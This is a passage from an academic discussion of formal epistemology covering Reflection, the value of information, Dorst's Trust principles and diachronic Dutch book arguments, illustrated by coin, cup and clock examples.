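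Dorst also needs a reason to allow evidence like that in COIN but exclude evidence like that in CUPS or in Das's sandalwood example. In earlier work he required that whenever two possible bodies of evidence overlap, one entails the other. To make the sandalwood example fit, he held that an agent that sees a red wall made of ordinary wood also rules out some possibilities in which the wall is red sandalwood. Das finds this arbitrary, because the agent has learned the wall's colour by looking and nothing by smelling it.

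## Trusting a later self without matching it

An agent that satisfies Value never expects to do worse by choosing later, using its later credences, than by choosing now. This kind of self-trust differs from Reflection because the agent needn't match its later credences or be able to predict them. The idea comes from a theorem about why free evidence is worth having, and the theorem's usual proof assumes that evidence is transparent.

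### Why free evidence is worth having

The statistician I. J. Good published the theorem in 1967. Das's *externalism and the value of information* illustrates it with a chemist who has litmus paper and must store a solution that is equally likely to be acidic or alkaline. If storing it correctly is worth 1 and incorrectly 0, testing first raises the expected value from 1/2 to 1.

In the general proof, each option has a utility in every world. Let E₁, ..., Eₙ be the propositions that could be the agent's total evidence, and suppose they form a partition. Let o be the option the agent would choose now.

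1. The expected utility of o is the sum of C(Eᵢ) × (the expected utility of o given Eᵢ) over all i, because the Eᵢ form a partition.
2. If the agent waits and learns Eᵢ, it will conditionalize and choose an option oᵢ with the highest expected utility given Eᵢ. So, given Eᵢ, oᵢ is at least as good as o.
3. The expected utility of waiting is the sum of C(Tᵢ) × (the expected utility of oᵢ given Tᵢ), where Tᵢ is the proposition that the agent's total evidence is Eᵢ. In a partition, Tᵢ and Eᵢ are true in the same worlds, so we can replace Tᵢ with Eᵢ.
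4. By step 2, each term of this new sum is at least as large as the matching term in step 1. Waiting is therefore at least as good as choosing o now.

Waiting is strictly better if the agent might learn something that would make o no longer one of the best options.

When the possible evidence overlaps, we can't make the replacement in step 3, which is also where the derivation of Reflection broke down.

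Dorst, in *Evidence*, stresses that Value leaves out other reasons people often have to avoid evidence: the resources needed to gather it, the risk of misusing it, and any effect that learning it might have on what the agent wants.

None of these reasons applies in CUPS, where the agent still has to avoid its evidence to decide correctly about the 40-cent ticket. The ticket pays $1 if the ball is under cup 2, so before the agent sees any evidence, the expected value of buying it is 1/3 − 0.40 = −0.067 dollars. But the agent will buy it whatever it learns, so leaving the decision to its later self amounts to buying the ticket now. Before it sees anything, the agent should be willing to pay up to 6.7 cents to have someone decline the ticket on its behalf.

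The same evidence can be useful for other decisions. Suppose another ticket costs 30 cents and pays $1 if the ball is under cup 1. Buying it now is worth 3.3 cents. If the agent waits, its later self will decline after "not 1" and buy after "not 3", so waiting is worth 18.3 cents. Value fails in CUPS because it covers every decision the agent could face, and waiting is worse for at least one.

### Overlapping evidence that is still worth having

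In 1989 John Geanakoplos proved that Good's result doesn't require the agent's possible evidence to form a partition. In Das's statement of the theorem, the agent starts with transparent evidence and loses none of it. Waiting is then at least as good as choosing now if the later evidence is true, satisfies positive access and is nested. Evidence is nested if, whenever two possible pieces of total evidence are compatible, one of them entails the other.

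COIN meets all three conditions. The agent learns either "heads" or a trivial proposition, and "heads" entails the trivial proposition. CUPS lacks positive access. It also isn't nested, because "not 1" and "not 3" are both true if the ball is under cup 2, but neither entails the other.

To see why the conditions are enough, we can start with any possible total evidence X. In some of the worlds that X leaves open, X is the agent's total evidence. In the others, by positive access, the agent has stronger evidence that entails X. Nesting lets us group these other worlds into non-overlapping blocks, one for each of the broadest pieces of stronger evidence.

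Suppose the later self does at least as well as any fixed option within each block, and let o be the option it chooses when its total evidence is X. It gets the utility of o in the worlds where X is its total evidence and does at least as well as o in every block, so it does at least as well as o over all of X. Since o is the best fixed option given X, the later self does at least as well over X as any fixed option. This also holds if X contains no blocks, because the later self then chooses o throughout X. The result therefore extends by induction from the strongest possible evidence to the weakest. By truth and nesting, the weakest pieces of evidence cover all the worlds without overlapping, so the result holds for the whole space.

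One of Das's examples has the structure of COIN. An agent is 99% confident that a wall is red, and the only other possibility is that it is white under a red light. A gamble wins $100 if the wall is red and loses $10,000 if it is white, so its expected value is now −$1. If the agent looks first, it will accept the gamble when the wall is red and decline it when the wall is white. The chance to look first is therefore worth $99, even though the agent can't tell when it is looking at a white wall.

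In another of Das's examples, which resembles the friend's restricted clock, evidence does serious harm. A wall is rusty red with probability 0.8, crimson with probability 0.1 and cardinal red with probability 0.1. The agent can distinguish crimson from cardinal red, but not rusty red from either. A gamble wins $100 if the wall is rusty red and loses $450 otherwise, so its expected value is now −$10.

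If the wall is crimson, the agent rules out cardinal red, its credence in rusty red rises to 8/9, and it accepts. It also accepts if the wall is cardinal red. But if the wall is rusty red, the agent rules out nothing and declines. It accepts exactly when it will lose, so waiting is worth −$90.

An externalist who wants to keep Good's result needs a reason to accept both positive access and nesting. Williamson rejects positive access because of the clock example. Das argues that even externalists who accept positive access shouldn't expect nesting to hold. In his view, negative access fails because our sources of information can go wrong without our noticing, and nesting also fails if an agent has two such sources that can go wrong independently.

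He illustrates this with a version of the sandalwood wall in which each trick has an independent probability of 1%. A gamble wins $100 if the wall is red sandalwood and loses $5,000 otherwise. Accepting now has an expected value of −$1.49, so declining is better. If the agent inspects the wall first, it will accept unless both tricks are in play, so waiting has an expected value of −$0.99. Declining now is still better.

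Das argues that Value can fail even for an agent that always knows which option it prefers. Assuming that agents always know this, which isn't true here, would therefore not save Value. The 40-cent ticket in CUPS is an example of such a failure, since the agent knows it will want to buy.

Dorst defends nesting with an argument about conditionals. Suppose an agent looks at two paintings. It can recognize a genuine painting, but it is unsure about a fake. If only the first painting is genuine, the agent is certain that the first is genuine and unsure about the second, so it is certain of the conditional "if they aren't both genuine, only the first is". Since the agent thinks they may both be genuine, Dorst infers that the conditional is true in that case too. But if we start from the case where only the second painting is genuine, the same reasoning shows that "if they aren't both genuine,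 only the second is" is also true when both are. An agent that sees two genuine paintings would then be certain of both conditionals, which conflict.

Dorst concludes that "both are genuine" covers several possibilities, which differ in which painting the agent has firmer evidence about. Nesting can hold if we separate these possibilities. But the argument assumes that the conditionals it uses are true or false in each world, and that an agent is certain of "if A, then B" whenever it is certain of B given A. An externalist could reject either assumption more easily than they could deny that sight and smell can fail independently.

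### When the rational credence refutes itself

Value describes which decisions an agent would hand over, but not how its present credences must be related to the later ones. David Christensen discussed a principle called Rational Reflection that might supply the relation:

C(A | the rational credence in A is r) = r.

This is the conditional form of Reflection, applied to the credences that the agent's evidence supports. An agent in CLOCK that is sure to conditionalize on its evidence can treat those credences as its later ones.

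CLOCK is a counterexample. With the hand at 52, the agent should give credence 1/3 to each of 51, 52 and 53, and so 2/3 to the hand being at an odd minute. The same is true at every even minute, while at every odd minute the rational credence in "odd" is 1/3. If the agent learns that the rational credence in "odd" is 2/3, it can infer that the hand is at an even minute. Its credence in "odd" should then be 0, not 2/3.

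The agent's evidence also leads it to make bad bets. Suppose it can bet $1 at 1:1 odds that the minute is odd or that it is even, or not bet. It will bet on "odd" whenever the minute is even and on "even" whenever the minute is odd, so it always loses. CLOCK therefore fails Value, although it satisfies the expectation form of Reflection.

Dorst calls this pattern "effacing evidence", where the agent is certain that the rational credence in a proposition will point away from the truth. He argues that a theory that allows effacing evidence can't explain why anyone should conform to their evidence. He distinguishes it from a case where someone threatens to empty a person's bank account if she is rational. The threat penalizes her for being rational, whereas an agent with effacing evidence has the same options as everyone else and is led by its rationality to choose the worst one.

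Rational Reflection fails because information about what the evidence supports can itself be new evidence. In 2013 Adam Elga proposed a repair, New Rational Reflection, which takes this into account. If ρ is a complete set of credences, the agent should satisfy

C(A | ρ is rational) = ρ(A | ρ is rational).

The agent defers to what ρ would become on learning that ρ was the rational credences to have. Let ρ be the credences that are rational when the hand is at 52. They assign 2/3 to "odd", but given that they are rational, the hand is at 52 and "odd" is false, so both sides of the equation are 0.

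The trouble is that any agent that knows it will conditionalize on true evidence satisfies this principle automatically. Suppose ρ comes from conditionalizing C on E, and let T be the proposition that the agent's total evidence is E. Then ρ is rational exactly when T is true. Since T entails E, conditionalizing C on E and then on T gives the same result as conditionalizing on T alone, so both sides of the equation equal C(A | T).

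In CUPS, the agent's credence in cup 2, given that its total evidence is "not 1", is 1/3 both before and after it learns "not 1". This satisfies Elga's principle, but the agent can still move to a credence of 1/2 in cup 2. The principle therefore can't be used to answer Gallow's complaint that conditionalization lets an externalist design experiments that are guaranteed to raise a credence.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that New Rational Reflection even permits deference to an "anti-expert" like the agent in Huttegger's two-world example, which is always confident that it is in the world it is not in. Someone who thinks the two worlds are equally likely satisfies the principle towards this expert, because both of them would become certain of the right world if they learned the expert's credences. But the expert would lose every bet it made on the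 world it thinks more likely.

### Thresholds instead of exact values

Dorst looks for a principle that is weaker than Reflection but still rules out anti-experts. He starts with Simple Trust:

C(A | C′(A) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every A and every t.

The agent's present credence in A must be at least t, given that its later credence in A will be at least t. For example, an agent that learns only that it will be at least 70% confident of rain should become at least 70% confident now. A theorem about logical inductors, a kind of computable reasoner, has a similar form.

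The threshold matters because the exact value of a later credence can be evidence against the proposition it concerns. In COIN, an agent who learns that its later credence in heads will be exactly 1/2 can infer that the coin landed tails, since heads would lead to a credence of 1. Learning only that the later credence will be at least 1/2 gives the agent no new information, so its credence stays at 1/2, which meets the threshold. For any threshold above 1/2, the later credence meets it only if the coin lands heads, so the agent's credence in heads given that condition is 1.

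Because a high credence in A is a low credence in not-A, the principle also requires the agent's present credence in A to be at most t, given that its later credence will be at most t. Together, these two requirements do not entail Reflection. In COIN, the agent's credence in heads is 1/2 given that its later credence will be at least 1/2, and 0 given that it will be at most 1/2. It is also 0 given that the later credence will be exactly 1/2, where Reflection requires 1/2.

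Dorst's full principle, Trust, also covers conditional credences. For any propositions A and B,

C(A | B and C′(A | B) ≥ t) ≥ t.

He proves that an agent satisfies Trust throughout a model exactly when its evidence has two features, which he compares to a map and a compass. As a map, the evidence shows how to respond to new information, so if the agent is certain that the rational credence lies within some range, its own credence must lie there too. As a compass, the evidence points towards the truth, so learning that the rational credence in A is above a threshold never lowers the agent's credence in A. In CLOCK the evidence fails as a compass, because learning that the rational credence in "odd" is at least 2/3 lowers the agent's credence in "odd" from 1/2 to 0.

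Trust also limits how far an agent's credence in a proposition can differ from its opinion of what that credence should be. *Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Dorst 2018) gives the rule for Simple Trust: if an agent has credence at least s that it should have credence at least t in A, then its credence in A must be at least s × t. For example, someone who is 90% confident that she should be at least 90% confident of A must be at least 81% confident of A. After tails in COIN, the agent is exactly at this limit, because it has credence 1/2 that it should be certain of heads and credence 1/2 in heads.

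The principle has a drawback for externalists. Dorst considers models in which every possible set of rational credences comes from conditionalizing the same prior. Trust holds throughout such a model exactly when the evidence has positive access and satisfies slightly weakened forms of truth and nesting, which apply only to worlds that the agent's evidence might leave open. Geanakoplos's conditions also guarantee Value in these models. Dorst reports that he arrived at Trust before he knew of Geanakoplos's theorem.

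Anyone who accepts Williamson's argument against positive access must therefore give up Trust, and Value with it. Dorst instead keeps Trust and argues that, if rational certainty goes with being in a position to know, a person in a position to know something is also in a position to know that she is.

### From propositions to quantities

Dorst conjectured that Trust and Value are equivalent even when the possible later credences don't share a prior. Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson, two of his co-authors on *Deference Done Better*, used a computer search to find a counterexample. It has three worlds and a gamble that wins 29 in world 1, loses 3 in world 2 and loses 13 in world 3.

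| Credences | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Expected payoff of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| Later, if in world 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| Later, if in world 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Later, if in world 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

The present agent satisfies Trust towards these later credences. But the later self will accept the gamble in every world, and the present agent expects the gamble to lose. Trust does not rule this out because it applies to one proposition at a time, while the value of this gamble depends on how the agent divides its credence among all three worlds.

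The solution that Dorst and colleagues propose is to apply the threshold to quantities. A quantity X is anything that has a number in each world, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the payoff of a bet. Let Est(X) be the agent's present estimate of X, meaning its expected value, and let Est′(X) be the later self's estimate. Total Trust is the condition

Est(X | Est′(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every X and every t.

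Total Trust reduces to Simple Trust when X is 1 if A is true and 0 if A is false. Total Trust fails when X is the payoff of the gamble, because the later estimate is certain to be at least 0.3 and the present estimate is −0.26.

Total Trust is equivalent to Value. One half of the proof shows that if Total Trust fails, so does Value. Suppose the present self's estimate of X, given that the later self's estimate is at least t, is some a less than t. Suppose also that the agent will have a choice between X and a fixed payment, where the payment is between a and t and higher than any possible later estimate below t. The later self will choose X exactly when its estimate is at least t. In those cases the present self expects X to be worth only a, which is less than the payment, so it would rather take the payment now than leave the choice to its later self.

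The other half shows that if Value fails, Total Trust fails too. It uses an unusual quantity, the advantage of a fixed option over whatever the later self will choose. For simplicity, we assume the later self never has two equally good options.

1. If Value fails, the present agent expects some fixed option to have a positive advantage. Total Trust would then require the later self to have a positive estimate of that advantage in at least one world, because if its estimate were never above zero, the present estimate couldn't be either.
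2. Of all the later self's estimates, for all the options and all the worlds that the present agent considers possible, take the largest. Call it m, and let o be the option that it concerns.
3. In any world where the later self's estimate of o's advantage is m, o must be the later self's favourite option. If it preferred another option, its estimate of that option's advantage would be greater than m.
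4. So in all of these worlds, the later self chooses o. The true advantage of o over its choice is therefore 0. Given that the later estimate is at least m, the present estimate is 0, which is less than m. This violates Total Trust.

A later self can estimate such an advantage as positive only if it is unsure what it will choose, and therefore unsure what its own credences are.

COIN satisfies Total Trust. Take any quantity with one value for heads and another for tails. The later self's estimate is the heads value after heads and the average of the two values after tails. If the heads value is higher, the later estimate exceeds the average only after heads, when it equals the quantity's actual value. If the tails value is higher, the later estimate exceeds the heads value only after tails, when the quantity's actual value is higher than the estimate. The later estimate is certain to meet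 any lower threshold, and the present estimate meets it too because it is the average. CUPS violates Total Trust. Let the quantity be 1 if the ball is under cup 2 and 0 otherwise. The later estimate is certain to be 1/2, but the present estimate is 1/3.

Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust holds exactly when two conditions are met, so it can also be checked without going through every quantity. First, the present credences must be a weighted average of the possible later ones, which is Huttegger's condition. Second, each possible set of later credences must be a weighted average of the other sets it leaves open and its own "informed" version, which is the result of updating it on the fact that it is the actual one.

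CUPS fails Huttegger's condition. In COIN, the informed version of the credences after tails is certain of tails, and the other set is certain of heads. Averaging these equally gives 1/2, as required. CLOCK passes Huttegger's condition but fails the condition on later credences. With the hand at 52, the later credences leave open 51, 52 and 53. The set for 51 gives some credence to 50, and the set for 53 gives some to 54, so neither can have any weight in the average. Only the informed version remains, and it is certain of 52, while the later credences also leave open 51 and 53.

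| Example | Reflection, conditional form | Reflection, expectation form | New Rational Reflection | Value and Total Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIN | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| CUPS | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| CLOCK | Fails | Holds | Holds | Fails |

An agent can therefore have good reason to let its later self decide even when it expects its credence to drift, as in COIN, and good reason not to let it decide even when it expects no drift, as in CLOCK.

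Value is also equivalent to immunity from a certain kind of Dutch book, and to a condition on accuracy. An agent satisfies Total Trust exactly when it expects its later estimate of every quantity to be at least as accurate as its present one, by every strictly proper measure of accuracy. Expecting improvement by a single measure is not enough. In CUPS, conditionalizing improves the agent's expected Brier score for the three cups together, even though the agent shouldn't let its later self decide about the ticket. Dorst and colleagues take the equivalence as some support for allowing many measures of accuracy. Someone who thinks the Brier score is the only correct measure would have to accept that an agent can expect its later self to be more accurate without trusting it to decide.

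### Agents that know their own credences

If the later self is introspective, Value and Reflection are equivalent. Reflection implies Value by essentially the same argument as Good's. Conditional on its later credences being ρ, the agent's present credences match ρ, so the option that is best according to ρ is also best according to those conditional credences. Averaging over all the possible later credences, the agent therefore expects waiting to be at least as good as choosing now.

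For the converse, suppose that Reflection fails: ρ gives A a credence of 0.7, but the agent's present credence in A, given that its later credences will be ρ, is only 0.5. The agent is offered a ticket that costs 60 cents and pays $1 if A is true, with a full refund unless the later credences are ρ. A later self with credences ρ knows its own credences, so it is certain that the ticket is valid, buys it, and expects to gain 10 cents. A later self with any other credences is certain of a refund and has nothing to gain or lose. The present agent expects to lose 10 cents if its later credences are ρ, so it would rather decline now. If its present conditional credence were above 0.7, a similar bet against A would have the same effect.

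This method doesn't work on the agent in COIN. After tails, its credence in heads is 1/2, but its present credence in heads given tails is 0. Suppose its later self is offered a 40-cent ticket on heads, with a refund unless its credence at that time is 1/2. The later self isn't sure that its credence is 1/2, and it realizes that the ticket is valid only if the coin landed tails, in which case the ticket loses. So it declines.

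Fukuda (2019), in *On the Consistency among Prior, Posteriors, and Information Sets*, derives a partition from similar assumptions. If an agent's present credences equal its expected later credences, and it knows its later credences when it has them, then its possible evidence forms a partition, except perhaps in cases with probability zero. Its later credences must also come from conditionalizing on that evidence. So an introspective agent that satisfies Value towards its later credences must have transparent evidence, which rules out cases like COIN.

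Externalists can separate Value from Reflection to some extent even for an agent that knows what it believes. Dorst applies his principles to the credences that the evidence supports, which may differ from the ones the agent has. An agent can be certain that its credence in rain is 0.7 and still wonder whether its evidence supports 0.6. Value towards the rational credences can then hold without Reflection, but the agent can't tell from this whether it can trust the credences it will actually have.

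The equivalence also depends on bets about the later credences themselves. If we consider only decisions about a particular question, an agent can satisfy Value towards an introspective later self without satisfying Reflection. Dorst and colleagues describe four equally likely worlds, with A true in the first two. In worlds 1 and 4, the later self will know which world it is in. In worlds 2 and 3, it will know only that it is in one of those two, and it will have credence 0.6 in A, although the present agent would have credence 0.5 given the same information. The later self is slightly overconfident there, but knowing whether A is true in the other two worlds makes up for this. The present agent should therefore let the later self make any decision that depends only on whether A is true.

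Gallow's rule has a similar limit. The agent's present credences about the number on the screen, conditional on which button it will press, are exactly those it will have after pressing that button, so it can leave any decision about the number to its later self. But suppose the agent is offered a gamble that pays $3 if it pressed button 1 or 3 and loses $1 if it pressed 2 or 4, except that it loses $100 if the screen showed 4. After pressing button 2, the agent is certain that the screen did not show 4 and has credence 0.32 that it pressed 1 or 3, so it expects to gain 28 cents and accepts. After pressing any other button, it has credence of at least 0.1 that the screen showed 4, so it declines. The agent therefore accepts only when it has pressed button 2, which means it loses $1 every time it accepts.

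## Betting arguments and what an agent learns from its own acts

Van Fraassen originally defended Reflection with a betting argument, as David Lewis had already done for conditionalization. The agent in CUPS conditionalizes but still violates Reflection, which makes it hard to accept both arguments. Whether both succeed depends largely on how far the agent, and whoever bets against it, can find out what its credences are.

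### Selling now and buying back later

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proved that an agent whose credences break the laws of probability is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Lewis extended their reasoning to changes in credence, using a diachronic Dutch book, in which the bets are offered at different times. The bookie is imaginary, and the loss is a test of whether the agent's credences fit together, not a prediction that the agent will lose money.

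Suppose an agent is about to learn whether E is true. Its credence in E is 1/2 and its credence in A given E is 0.8, but if it learns E, its credence in A will become 0.6.

1. Beforehand, the bookie sells the agent a ticket for 80 cents. The ticket pays $1 if A is true, with a refund if E is false.
2. The bookie also offers a side bet, on which the agent wins 10 cents if E is true and loses 10 cents if E is false.
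3. If the agent learns E, the bookie buys the ticket back for 60 cents.

If E is false, the agent gets its refund and loses 10 cents on the side bet. If E is true, it loses 20 cents on the ticket and wins 10 on the side bet. So it loses 10 cents either way, although every bet was fair by its credences at the time. If its credence were going to move above 0.8, the bookie would reverse the bets. Brian Skyrms proved in 1987 that no such strategy works against an agent that conditionalizes, provided it always learns the true member of a partition.

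Van Fraassen's Dutch book has the same structure, with a proposition about the agent's later credence in place of E. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, considers someone who might become sure that she can drive safely after ten drinks. Suppose she knows the drinks will make her sure of this, but her credence in it is now only 0.05. She'll sell a ticket on it for 5 cents today and buy it back for $1 after the drinks, losing 95 cents. Van Fraassen's argument seems to imply that she should already be sure, which hardly anyone would accept. As Briggs explains, such cases also worry defenders of conditionalization, because their argument relies on the same kind of bets.

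Exploiting the agent is even easier in CUPS, because the bookie needs no side bet and doesn't have to know what the agent learned. Before the reveal, the agent's credence that the ball is in cup 2 is 1/3, so it will sell for 34 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the ball is there. Afterwards its credence is 1/2, so it will buy such a ticket for 49 cents. The two tickets cancel out, and the agent has lost 15 cents wherever the ball is. An agent fails Huttegger's test if its present credences are not a weighted average of its possible later ones. Any such agent can be exploited this simply, because there is always some bet that it will sell now for less than it is certain to pay for it later.

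The betting argument for conditionalization becomes an argument against it when an agent's possible pieces of evidence can overlap. Gallow warns that the theorems behind the argument need the assumption that rules out overlap. Zendejas Medina faults the argument, not conditionalization, for relying on a mistaken view of what it takes to carry out an earlier plan.

Das states the conflict more generally in the abstract of a talk (Jowett Society, 2018). He counts a series of bets as a Dutch book if it risks a loss without any chance of a gain, and he holds that a plan for updating is immune to Dutch books if and only if it is both transparent and reflective. A plan is transparent if an agent that follows it is certain exactly what its evidence is. A plan is reflective if an agent that follows it can't engage in biased inquiry, which Das defines narrowly as inquiry that is guaranteed to raise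 a credence.

Conditionalization violates both conditions in CUPS. In COIN it violates only transparency, but on Das's account that is enough to make the agent exploitable. The bookie presumably has to choose some bets based on what the agent has learned, since no list of bets drawn up in advance guarantees a loss in COIN. Das concludes that if externalism is true, an agent that plans to conditionalize can be open to a Dutch book by its own lights. He thinks this casts doubt on using diachronic Dutch books to justify any plan for updating.

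### Can the bookie see the credence?

Rescorla wants to reject the Dutch book argument for Reflection without giving up the one for conditionalization. His article appeared in *Noûs* in 2023, with a reply from van Fraassen.

Briggs had already tried to separate the two arguments by asking whether the bets would also lose money in certain worlds where the agent doesn't accept them. Mahtani (2012), in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, replied that this test is too strict a standard for coherence and rules out some cases of self-doubt that it should allow. Rescorla agrees that the test fails and looks instead at what the bookie has to know.

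Suppose an agent thinks it 50% likely that its later credence in A will be 0.7, but its present credence in A, conditional on that, is only 0.5. Van Fraassen's bookie buys a ticket on A from the agent for 50 cents, and the sale is refunded unless the later credence is 0.7. In a side bet, the agent wins 10 cents if the later credence is 0.7 and loses 10 cents otherwise. If the later credence is 0.7, the bookie then sells the agent a ticket on A for 70 cents. The agent loses 10 cents in every case.

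But this works only if the bookie can tell when the agent's credence is 0.7. If the bookie doesn't notice and A turns out to be false, the agent keeps the 50 cents and the 10 cents from the side bet. Van Fraassen might answer that the agent surely knows its own credence, so it is fair to let the bookie know it too. Rescorla denies that the agent must know its own credence. For example, a defence attorney may be almost sure that his client is guilty but have convinced himself that he is less sure than that.

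Lewis's book makes a similar assumption, that whatever the agent and the bookie become certain of is true. Rescorla shows that the book works without this assumption. In the example with E, the bookie should offer the 60 cents whatever they have become certain of, and add a refund if E is false. An agent that is certain that E is false has no reason to refuse, since it expects the refund. It then loses 10 cents even if it is wrong about E. *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false* (Pettigrew 2023) derives this book as a special case of a more general one.

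Van Fraassen's book can't be repaired in this way. Suppose the agent becomes certain that its later credence in A is 0.7 and conditionalizes on this. Its credence in A is then 0.5, so it declines to pay 70 cents for a bet on A. It avoids the sure loss, although it is certain of something false about its own credence. Rescorla proves that a conditionalizer whose credences obey the laws of probability is safe from all books of this kind, whether or not it satisfies Reflection. He grants that there may be a good betting argument against violating Reflection for an agent that has perfect access to its own credences and can't regard a failure of that access as possible, but he isn't worried because he thinks no such agents exist.

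However, the theorem doesn't protect the agent in CUPS. Rescorla assumes that the agent becomes certain of a member of a partition, whether or not that member is true, but "not 1" and "not 3" overlap, so they can't belong to the same partition. The difficulty of observing credences doesn't protect the agent either, because the bookie makes the same two offers whatever happens. Rescorla's objection therefore works against van Fraassen's particular Dutch book, but externalists who conditionalize still have to explain the sure loss in CUPS.

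In his reply, *Reflection and conditionalization* (2023), van Fraassen appeals to the practical demands on an updating policy to defend several principles that Rescorla rejects. As Zollman and Dorst report it, one of his arguments is that an agent unsure of its own credences could end up making absurd assertions, such as that something is 40% likely but that the agent has no idea how likely it thinks this is. They answer that this sounds absurd only because we assume the speaker knows that the first half of the sentence reliably expresses her credence. There is nothing odd about someone guessing that she is about 40% confident and adding that it might be 30% or 50%.

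### Two ways to end up at one half

Zollman and Dorst's article depends on this assumption of reliability. They compare two agents that expect to become certain of heads if a coin lands heads and to stay 1/2 confident in heads if it lands tails. The non-introspective agent, the one in COIN, can't tell after tails that it is unsure.

The unstable agent always knows its own credences. If the coin lands tails, the agent knows that it is unsure, and given what it expected beforehand, it should conclude that the coin landed tails. Instead, it starts to take seriously a possibility it had ruled out, that the coin landed heads but the agent failed to become certain.

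| Unstable agent's credences | Tails | Heads, and it becomes certain | Heads, and it stays unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Afterwards, if it becomes certain | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Afterwards, if it stays unsure | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Both agents violate Reflection by the same amount, since each expects its credence in heads to rise from 1/2 to 3/4. Whether a bookie can exploit them depends on how the betting works.

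The agent posts its credence in each proposition as a price, and the bookie may buy or sell at that price. Today the bookie buys a ticket on heads from the agent for 50 cents. If tomorrow's price is $1, he does nothing. If it is 50 cents, he sells the agent two tickets on heads. After heads, the agent has received 50 cents and must pay out $1, so it loses 50 cents. After tails, it has received 50 cents and spent $1 on worthless tickets, so it again loses 50 cents.

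The bookie reacts to the agent's price, so it seems fair to let the agent react to it too. The non-introspective agent can reason that it would post a price of 50 cents only after tails. It then becomes certain of tails and changes the price before the bookie can use it. This reasoning doesn't help the unstable agent, which already knew that its credence was 1/2 and failed to infer tails.

In the offered-bets version, the bookie names the prices and the agent only accepts or refuses, since it may seem unfair to make an agent post prices if it doesn't know its own credences. Today the bookie buys ten tickets on heads from the agent for $5. Tomorrow he offers to sell one of them back for 99 cents, as a test. After heads, the agent accepts, pays out on the other nine tickets and ends up $4.99 down. After tails, it refuses, and the bookie offers it twenty tickets on heads for $10. The agent accepts,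 because that price is fair at a credence of 1/2, and ends up $5 down.

The non-introspective agent would refuse the test bet only after tails, so it can again learn from its own refusal that the coin landed tails. It then turns down the twenty tickets and keeps the $5 from the first day.

**Fixed options.** The bookie now has to decide in advance which bets to offer on each day, and can't change them in response to what the agent does. He may still offer complicated bets. Two of them are enough to exploit the unstable agent:

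| Unstable agent's payoff | Tails | Heads, and it becomes certain | Heads, and it stays unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet offered before the toss | $2 | −$1 | −$100 |
| Bet offered afterwards | −$3 | $0 | $7 |
| Total | −$1 | −$1 | −$93 |

Before the toss, the agent gives no credence to the case in which it loses $100, so it values the first bet at 50 cents. If it is later unsure, it thinks tails and the last case are equally likely and values the second bet at $2. If it is instead certain of heads, the second bet costs it nothing, so it still accepts.

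No fixed list of bets guarantees a loss for the non-introspective agent. Zollman and Dorst infer this from the fact that COIN satisfies Value, but we can also check it directly. After tails, the agent accepts a bet only if its payoffs for heads and for tails add up to at least zero, so any bet that loses on tails would win at least as much on heads. After heads, the agent accepts every bet that wins on heads and none that loses. Tomorrow's bets therefore win at least as much after heads as they lose after tails. Today's bets also have payoffs that add up to at least zero, since the agent thinks heads and tails equally likely. So the total payoffs over both days can't be negative for both heads and tails.

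The results, with payoffs after heads and after tails, are as follows.

| Set-up | Unstable agent | Non-introspective agent that ignores its own acts | Non-introspective agent that learns from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted prices | −$0.50, −$0.50 | −$0.50, −$0.50 | −$0.50, +$0.50 |
| Offered bets | −$4.99, −$5.00 | −$4.99, −$5.00 | −$4.99, +$5.00 |
| Fixed options | −$1, −$1 | No sure loss possible | No sure loss possible |

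### Acting as a test of what one believes

Defenders of non-introspective agents therefore face a dilemma. If the agent learns from its acts, it avoids the first two books, but it also stops violating Reflection as soon as it does anything that reveals its credence. If it doesn't learn from them, the bookie can exploit it. Zollman and Dorst compare an agent that knows it acts reliably on its credences to someone who carries a perfect brain scanner. Such an agent may not know what it believes, but it can find out whenever it likes. For example, it could ask itself for a credence and agree to accept a penalty set by the Brier score, because its best answer would then be its actual credence.

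An agent does not learn something from every act. Suppose it is offered a bet that wins $2 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. The agent accepts whether its credence in heads is 1 or 1/2, so it learns nothing by accepting. An agent that had worked out that the coin landed tails would refuse. The violation of Reflection therefore affects what the agent does, but perhaps not for long.

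Zollman and Dorst don't think the agent should satisfy Reflection at any price. It could do so by ignoring the evidence when the coin lands heads and staying at 1/2 in both cases. But it would then have less information after heads and no more after tails, and no decision would go better as a result. Raising its present credence to match the expected 3/4 doesn't work either. If it still becomes certain after heads and keeps its new credence after tails, its expected later credence rises to

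0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.9375.

The agent would have to keep raising its confidence until it was certain that a coin nobody has tossed yet will land heads. The only good way for it to satisfy Reflection is to infer tails from the fact that it isn't certain of heads. The agent should make this inference if it can. Otherwise it must choose between being incoherent and throwing away information, and incoherence isn't obviously worse.

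One could stipulate that the agent cannot learn from its own behaviour. Zollman and Dorst find this unsatisfying, because most sensible agents can learn about themselves as they learn about other people. The stipulation also comes close to excusing violations of Reflection in agents who can't avoid them. Zollman and Dorst think a better defence would make the agent's acts informative but unreliable evidence of what it believes.

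### Noise between credence and act

Cognitive scientists have several models in which people act on a distorted version of their credences. In the simplest, an agent with credence t acts as if its credence were t + ε, where ε is random noise from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the standard deviation is 0.1, an agent with a credence of 0.4 in A will accept an even-odds bet on A about 16% of the time. So if it sees itself accept, it can't be certain that its credence is at least 0.5.

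In the sampling model, the agent consults its credence by imagining possibilities. If its credence in A is t, each possibility it draws has probability t of being one in which A is true. The agent acts on the proportion of drawn possibilities in which A is true, which tends to be closer to t the more it draws.

COIN shows how much uncertainty this leaves. Suppose the agent draws three samples. If it is certain of heads, all three will be heads. If its credence is 1/2, all three will be heads one time in eight. If any sample is tails, the agent can infer that it isn't certain of heads and that the coin landed tails. But after three heads, it still can't tell what its credence was. If the coin landed tails, the agent should now raise its credence in heads from 1/2 to 8/9, and it still violates Reflection.

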